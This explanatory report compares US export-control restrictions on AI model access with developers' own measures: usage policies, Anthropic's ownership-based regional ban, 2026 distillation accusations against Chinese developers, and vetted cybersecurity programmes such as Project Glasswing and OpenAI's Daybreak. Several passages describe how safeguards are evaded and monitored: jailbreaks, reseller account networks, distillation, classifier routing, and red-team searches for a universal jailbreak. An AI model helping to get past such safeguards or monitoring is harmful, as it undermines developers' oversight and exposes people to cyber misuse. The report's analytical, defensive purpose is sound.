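# Government Restrictions on Access to AI Models, Compared with Developers' Voluntary Safety Measures

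## How access to an AI model is limited, and by whom

An access restriction limits who may use an AI model, rather than what the model will do, such as refusing to write malicious code for anyone. Both companies and governments impose access restrictions. A company that runs a model as a service owns that service, so it may turn customers away unless its contracts or general law, such as the rules against discrimination, prevent it. A government does not own the service and may forbid a sale only if a specific law lets it. For most of the short history of commercial AI models, companies made these choices themselves. Then in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) described this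 as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

### Weights, hosted access and outputs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. Most customers of the leading US developers never get a copy. They have hosted access, which means they send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), and the provider's servers run the model and return its outputs, which may be text, computer code or images. A government or a company can try to restrict weights, hosted access or outputs, and a limit on one does not necessarily apply to the others.

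If the US government forbade the transfer of a model's weights to foreigners, the ban would affect the developer's own staff who have access to the weights and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them might be the researchers the company needs to fix whatever had worried the government. A user in Berlin could still type questions into an app because, as Rozenshtein points out, the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers.

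A ban on hosted access stops the user in Berlin at once, but it does nothing about copies of the weights that are already outside the company. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and run the model at home or on rented machines. US export law has trouble reaching published material too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software generally falls outside the rules once someone has made it available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, for instance by posting it on an open website. (The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, is the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls on civilian goods.)

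Outputs are the hardest to restrict. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter between the model and the user. Either measure leaves every account open and works only until someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A permitted customer can also forward answers to a barred one, or collect them in bulk and train another model on them. Training on a model's answers is called distillation, and it can copy abilities without access to the weights.

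A government might still try to control dangerous outputs directly. US export rules cover "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's answers, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the argument covers only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that the developer's filters are not good enough, which is a factual question about a particular model.

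### What a developer relies on

A developer limits access to its models through contracts and through control of its servers. The contracts include a usage policy, which sets out who may use the models and for what. Because the company controls the servers, it can enforce these rules without going to court first, by closing an account, refusing connections from a country or withdrawing a model altogether. It can also verify a customer's identity, ownership or purpose before granting access, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Under vetted access, it releases a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users it has approved.

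A developer can do all of this without a statute and without proving that the customer is dangerous. But a customer whom one company refuses can try a competitor, and a usage policy binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer also knows only as much about its users as it has chosen to collect. Governments face the same limit, because they cannot directly cut off access to a model on a private company's servers and have to make the company do it.

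### From statute to order

A US agency needs legal authority to make a company cut off someone's access to an AI model. Congress passes a statute, the agency writes regulations under it, and an order applies those regulations to a particular company. Export control law has so far been the most important source of this authority for AI models.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the statute behind US controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. *Authority of the President*, a central section of ECRA in the U.S. Code, requires the president to control the export of items subject to US jurisdiction and to protect American technology by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreign persons, wherever they are. Congress assigned the Secretary of Commerce to run the system. The Secretary keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences to export them and maintains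 a process for telling people when they need one.

BIS has turned these powers into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and their starting point is permission. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a person needs no licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement". So three things have to be true before BIS can stop a transaction for want of a licence:

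- The item is subject to the EAR. Nearly everything in the United States or of US origin is, apart from exclusions such as published material.
- Someone is exporting it, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user or use within a foreign country.
- A specific provision requires a licence for that item, destination, user or use.

An ordinary office chair made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, and nobody needs a licence to ship it to France.

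"Export" here includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, or any entity not organised under US law. For example, if an employer lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India.

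Many licence requirements depend on an item's place on the control list and its destination, but others depend on who will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is an example of the second kind. It requires a company to get a licence to export any item subject to the EAR, even one not on the control list, if the company knows the item is meant for the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

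Under the same provision, BIS can require a licence even when the company knows of no problem. It may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports now need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of the item ending up with one of those services. This notice, which lawyers call an is-informed letter, takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the government does not make these letters public. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to US exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment over sales to China, often ahead of a broader public restriction. Just Security describes the power in terms of weapons of mass destruction, but the ECRA clause that lets Commerce notify a person individually that an export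 needs a licence does not require a link to such weapons.

A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence. ECRA entitles applicants to learn the reason for a refusal, and Congress stated, without setting a binding deadline, that decisions should generally come within 30 days. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence provision with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement can amount to a ban. A company that knowingly exports without the licence violates one of the EAR's ten general prohibitions and faces sanctions.

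A letter requiring an export licence has no effect if the company is not exporting anything. The Commerce Department considers a foreigner's use of a hosted model to be an export, but this is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's position novel.

A rule can also exist without restricting anyone. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a licence requirement for the weights of some advanced models to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it, and in May 2025, under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the text only in November 2026, 22 months after the rule was issued.

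The US government could also restrict access under laws other than export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, allows the president to block dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. Procurement law governs what federal agencies buy and from whom, so the government can use it to exclude a supplier from federal work without banning sales to everyone else.

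### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Before the US government compelled any developer to restrict access to a model, it asked developers for voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no statute required them to make. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight of these from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangers before major releases (red-teaming), especially weapons and cyber risks. They also agreed to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased weights, reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two promises,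 to research harms to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change, were less concrete.

Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

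Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments in September 2023, including the model developers Cohere and Stability and the chip designer Nvidia. Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists all fifteen signatories. The administration acknowledged the limits of the pledges, presenting them in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), as a "bridge to government action".

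An international round followed in May 2024, when 16 organisations at a summit in Seoul accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine had already signed at the White House. The other seven included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments.

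The Seoul text is stricter than the White House one. Each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it could not bring the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. As written, this is a strong promise to withhold a model from everybody. But each organisation sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

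None of the three rounds deals much with who may be a customer. The only access limit in the July 2023 text applies to staff, who could handle unreleased weights only if their jobs required it. The promised reports on "appropriate and inappropriate use" cover what models are used for, not who uses them. The Seoul text comes a little closer, since a company may define its thresholds partly by the context in which it deploys a model. A company could therefore use its framework to restrict a risky model to approved users, but it is not required to. It could keep all of these promises and still sell to or refuse any customer the law allowed. Each company continued to set its rules on customers in its usage policy.

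### Five questions for any restriction

A user can see the same error message whether a developer's usage policy or a government export order blocks access. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask who made the decision, on what authority, whom it shut out, how it was enforced, and what remedy affected parties had.

It is not always obvious who decided to limit access. In June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, another AI developer decided to release new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In such cases it helps to ask whether the government had legal authority, because a company can lawfully decline a request that has no statute behind it, whatever the practical consequences.

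A measure may also shut out more people than it names. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the two models off for Americans as well. The developer enforces limits on hosted access, whether they are the government's or its own, because it runs the servers. A customer who breaks a usage policy loses an account, while a developer that defies a licence requirement faces government sanctions.

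Remedies vary the most. A customer whom a developer turns away can use whatever appeal the company offers and bring any claim it has under the contract. A developer that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a licence or go to court. Its customers have fewer options, because BIS addresses the letter to the developer and does not publish it, and the licence procedure is for exporters. They can still go to court. By the end of June 2026, one of Anthropic's customers, a business with employees in Canada, had asked a judge to set the order aside.

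## Usage policies and bans on regions and owners

Anthropic sets out its rules for customers in several linked documents. The longest, the *Usage Policy*, deals almost entirely with conduct. It forbids using Claude to develop weapons, break into computer networks or run disinformation campaigns, among many other things. It applies to everyone who submits a request, including people who reach Claude through another company's product. A separate *Supported Regions Policy* covers the countries where Anthropic offers its models. Business customers accept both policies when they agree to the *Commercial Terms of Service*.

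If Anthropic thinks a user has broken a conduct rule, it may warn them or restrict their access by slowing, limiting, suspending or closing their account. Several conduct rules also help enforce the regional policy by forbidding users to open a new account after a ban, resell Claude without permission or give access to someone the policy excludes. Users also may not train another model on Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can negotiate different limits with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate, though its limits on military use led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

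### The ownership test

Before September 2025, a company in Shanghai could not become an Anthropic customer, but its subsidiary in another country often could. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Claude is not available, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

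A software firm in Singapore with local staff and clients would be eligible by location, but it would fail Anthropic's ownership test if a company in Hangzhou held 80% of its shares. It would still fail if the parent moved those shares into a holding company in Luxembourg, because indirect ownership counts. If the parent reduced its stake to exactly 50%, the firm would pass the numerical test but might still fall under the ban, since Anthropic gave majority ownership only as one example of control. The ban could plausibly also cover a firm whose parent holds 45% and has the right to appoint the board. Anthropic did not define control further in the announcement, which leaves the company to judge such cases itself.

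The numerical test applies to corporate owners, regardless of employees' nationality, so a Chinese citizen who works for a German carmaker in Stuttgart can use Claude through the employer's account.

The rule also shuts out companies under majority control from Russia, Iran and North Korea, The Decoder reported. An Anthropic executive put the cost to revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, said in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* that no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public prohibition of this kind before. OpenAI had been refusing customers by location for some time, but restricting them by ownership was new.

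### Country lists and the Singapore sales

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and may block or suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else or offer access there. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that OpenAI was tightening enforcement of this existing policy. The company announced in June 2024 that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on the list at the time. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of rival models, were already posting notices encouraging OpenAI's Chinese users to switch to them.

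OpenAI has not adopted Anthropic's ownership test. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies that the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military. The sales were still legal, as Il Sole 24 Ore noted. So the Singapore firm in the example above could have tried OpenAI or Google instead.

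Both companies defended their approach. According to a Ukrainian summary of the story, InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), OpenAI said it serves Chinese-owned businesses where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and that it does not decide access based on citizenship or corporate origin alone. Google pointed to terms that forbid distillation in Hong Kong and Singapore, but conceded that geographic limits are easy to get around.

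### Authority from contract

Anthropic does not need a statute to bar Chinese-owned firms. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a seller may choose its customers freely if it has no purpose of creating or keeping a monopoly. The case concerned a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who undercut its recommended prices.

Once Anthropic has accepted a business customer, the contract governs how it can end or interrupt the service:

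| Ground | What Anthropic can do |
|---|---|
| No particular reason ("convenience") | Terminate on 30 days' notice |
| The customer's material breach | Terminate after 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the breach in that time |
| Reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service | Terminate immediately on giving notice |
| Reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the usage, region or competition rules | Suspend access, with reasonable efforts to give written notice |

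A customer who disagrees must first try to settle the matter informally. After 45 days, either side can go to binding arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. The customer cannot join a class action. Anthropic's terms cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, exclude lost profits, and rule out any liability for losses from a suspension. The contract does allow the customer to ask a court for an order instead of money. But Anthropic can end the agreement without cause, so a customer who proved that it had broken no rule could still lose access a month later.

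A company that Anthropic refuses from the start has no contract to rely on, so it would need a law that forbids the refusal.

### Legal limits on choosing customers

Sanctions law forbids developers to accept certain customers. A developer's usage policy can be stricter than the sanctions but not more lenient. Anthropic also forbids its customers to give access to anyone whom US sanctions cover. The US Treasury treats an entity as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of it, a slightly lower threshold than Anthropic's. A joint venture exactly half owned by a sanctioned company would fall below Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic would still have to turn it away unless the Treasury had authorised the dealing.

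A seller can be liable for sales it makes through a distributor. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), a US exporter had sold car stereos to a distributor in Dubai. A federal appeals court held that the exporter could be liable if it had reason to know the goods were meant for Iran, even if the Treasury did not prove that they had arrived there. A developer that sells through resellers might face a similar argument, although the case concerned goods and not a hosted service.

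Discrimination law protects people more than it protects companies. Section 1981, a federal civil rights provision from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It clearly covers race, but federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it also stops private businesses from discriminating by citizenship. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader and protects customers against discrimination by national origin or citizenship. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that a person who visits a website intending to use its services, and finds terms that exclude them, can sue under the act without signing up first.

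Neither law protects a would-be user in Shanghai, because Section 1981 covers people within the jurisdiction of the United States and the Unruh Act covers people within that of California. The Singapore firm would also struggle to make a claim, because Anthropic refused it over the location of its parent's headquarters. If Anthropic barred Chinese citizens living in San Francisco, they would have a much stronger case.

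Employment law matters when a customer applies a developer's restriction to its own staff. Federal law bars employers from discriminating by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that this does not in itself cover citizenship. Congress later prohibited citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing against US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A developer's private policy is none of these. If a developer allowed only US citizens to use its model, and an employer dismissed a refugee engineer because she could not use it, the employer could not cite the developer's terms as a defence, though a government order might provide one.

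*Colgate* protects a seller's independent decision, but competition law can restrict developers that act together. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that manufacturers and distributors had agreed with a larger neighbouring store not to supply it on normal terms. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement would be an unlawful group boycott, even though the victim was a single small business. Later decisions have treated some joint refusals more leniently, but an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to refuse Alibaba would carry an obvious legal risk. The companies are cautious even about sharing information on suspicious accounts. According to the technology site Noqta, Anthropic has asked the Trump administration to clarify antitrust guidelines so that US developers can share more information about distillation attempts.

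Courts have ruled on the right to refuse a customer and its limits in disputes about soap, car stereos, online payments, factory jobs and household appliances. None of these rulings settles whether an AI developer may deny a country or a foreign-owned company access to its model.

### How developers enforce the bans

The simplest signal is the location of the network traffic, but it can flag the wrong people. In 2024 The Decoder described a developer whom OpenAI had warned about traffic from unsupported regions. The developer tried to block the traffic but had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one was responsible. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support team indicated that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. These requests made up about 5% of the traffic and had apparently come through an app on Cloudflare, a company whose network carries other companies'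 web traffic.

Ownership is harder to detect, because a request from a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore looks like a request from any other firm there. Anthropic's contract requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic can also compare what a customer tells it with corporate records, but a holding company or nominee shareholder can make those records misleading. Identity checks don't help if someone other than the person who passed them uses the account.

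Developers look for connections between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data attached to requests. The company also looks for an unusual number of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. A single such prompt can look harmless, so the company has to examine many accounts together.

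Account bans are weak mainly because accounts are replaceable. Commercial resellers buy access to Claude and resell it to people Anthropic would refuse, spreading the requests over many accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller moves the work to another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with ordinary customers' requests mixed in. An individual who loses an account may give up, but an organisation that can pay a reseller has little reason to. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, Anthropic acknowledged that its ban on Chinese-owned companies was difficult to enforce and said it had begun blocking ways around it.

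### The distillation disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms and regional restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. It said the developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

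Anthropic gave different evidence for each accusation. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It published a summary of this evidence but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

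Anthropic later made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the chair and the senior Democrat of the US Senate Banking Committee. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the company wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only around 26 a day for each account, no more than a busy programmer might make. These figures measure how much access Anthropic believes the operators obtained, not how much any Qwen model improved as a result.

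OpenAI's actions give the Alibaba accusation some support. The company suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over concerns about illicit use, as OODA Loop reported, and informed the US authorities. It disclosed this in July, after the Financial Times contacted it about the Singapore sales.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and argued that distillation is common across the industry.

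The US government made a similar accusation in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 and had changed its methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

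China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims baseless in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying US companies had distilled Chinese models too, and argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after their American rivals for distillation to explain them. Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching to a new model within a day, if correct, weakens the argument about timing. The ministry's claim that distillation is a common practice is stronger. Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models, but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

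A breach of Anthropic's terms does not automatically break export law. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and that Anthropic has asked the government for help. Anthropic's own defences may be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres now threaten to delay the model further. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said could match much larger ones.

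### Whether a company should make this choice

Anthropic justifies the ownership ban by arguing that the Chinese government can require companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, regardless of their employees' wishes, and that a subsidiary in Singapore is still subject to that pressure. Such a subsidiary could use Claude to build products for the Chinese military or to train a competing model. Anthropic could act on this concern without waiting for Congress, and the later Singapore sales showed that US law had left this route open. Anthropic gave up revenue by imposing the ban, but the ban also serves its commercial interests because it keeps out some of the competitors most likely to copy its models.

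One objection is that a private company is making foreign policy. Anthropic wrote that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests", then imposed its view of those interests on businesses in countries that had no say. Voters can remove a government whose foreign policy they dislike, and a company the government blacklists can challenge the decision in court. Alibaba sued the Defense Department in June 2026 over its place on the 1260H list, according to Noqta. The Singapore firm has no comparable claim against Anthropic, and because the ban depends on ownership, the firm gets no chance to show that its own work is harmless.

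Defenders of the ban can reply that Anthropic has only chosen its own customers. It cannot freeze a banned firm's bank account or stop OpenAI from serving that firm. Selling to everyone the law allows would also affect other countries, so Anthropic has no neutral option. Congress can legislate if it thinks the ban is too broad or too narrow.

This is a good answer as long as the excluded firm can buy from another developer, but that option also weakens the security argument for the ban. One developer's ban does little to keep advanced AI from Alibaba if Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can buy it from two others. A ban adopted by every leading developer would protect more, but it would leave the excluded companies with few comparable suppliers. The developers together would then be exercising something close to a government's power over trade, and if they had agreed on the ban among themselves,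 they might also have broken antitrust law. A government that wants a uniform ban can impose one by statute or regulation, which affected companies could then challenge in court.

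## Identity checks and vetted access programmes

Bans based on a customer's region or ownership are too crude for a model that can break into computer systems, because a defender and an attacker may live in the same country and type the same request. Suppose a hospital's security team finds a flaw in its patient records system and asks a model to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, to see how much damage an intruder could do. A ransomware gang would want the same code, and the developer cannot tell from the request which of them sent it.

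Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted access programmes for cybersecurity, in which they check who applicants are before giving them access to restricted capabilities. They can turn applicants away because they are free to choose their customers, which is also the basis for the regional bans.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead it gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain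 critical software. They could look for and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA,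 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were also let in.

The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers and get a patch onto users' machines. When it launched a follow-up effort in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

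### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse while someone is using the model. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners. It said at the launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

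Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. They are meant to block ransomware and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders, and to allow benign work such as debugging or reading security logs. A third category, low-risk dual use, covers tasks like scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.

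High-risk dual use is the category that calls for vetting. It includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful work in this category differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either from the hospital's request. Fable 5 therefore blocks such requests for all users, while Mythos 5 can answer them because Anthropic has already checked who its users are.

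This arrangement depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them may reach some of the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour) and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, but a week later it judged that its new safeguards were good enough.

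### The steps of a check

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams access to weaker models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the generally available models block most cyber work, and that defenders also need access to the most powerful capabilities. All three tiers of the merged programme include Mythos models, with different safeguards. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

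| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

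Suppose a six-person penetration testing firm in Lisbon applies for Red Team Access. The person applying for the firm first photographs a physical passport or identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs do not count. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company called Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This step establishes that a real person is applying, but not what that person intends.

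Next, the firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number. A bank would also ask for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Anthropic's published checklist does not mention them, even though its regional policy depends on who owns a company. The registration number may help identify them, depending on the country. Britain's companies register names the people with significant control over a company, while Delaware's does not publish owners.

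The firm must then state its purpose and support it with evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts certain industry accreditations, or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
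- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses logins that resist phishing. These controls matter because anyone who took over the firm's account would also gain access to the unlocked model. Approval at first covers only the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to work for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model themselves.

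Once a firm is approved, Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor its requests, and classifiers still block work outside its tier. Some activities, including extortion and election interference, are prohibited in every tier.

Anthropic also keeps data for monitoring. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days, even for business customers that had previously arranged to have nothing stored. Like distillation, some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. If Anthropic deleted every prompt immediately, it could not see the pattern. It also uses the records to find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read stored conversations by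 default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The last step is removal. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is one ground for removal. If the Lisbon firm goes over its 75 users, it loses the programme's benefits in every workspace until it is back under the limit. An applicant that Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, and a user whose account it closes can appeal, though to Anthropic's own safeguards team. Removal prevents future use, but the firm keeps any exploit it has already saved.

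### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they are cybersecurity defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers.

Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several of OpenAI's models for defensive work such as analysing malware or testing whether a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers authorised simulated attacks and controlled vulnerability research, and gives access to models built for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Only organisations can apply for Red, though a few individuals have it as an exception. Red members need separate approval for the newer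 GPT-6 Cyber. Blue has no effect on the latest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, where only Red reduces refusals. OpenAI's guide to the programme does not include the number of participants.

An individual applicant must complete a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and protect the account with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Members who don't set up a passkey keep ChatGPT but return to standard access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the passkey deadline as 1 September 2026, but a later OpenAI help page gives existing users until 1 October.

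The application form for organisations asks who they are, who is applying, what relationship they have with OpenAI and how they plan to use the access. It also contains legal terms and attestations. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion is separate from whether the applicant is dangerous, so an honest consultant with two clients could pass every safety test and still seem less useful than a large software company.

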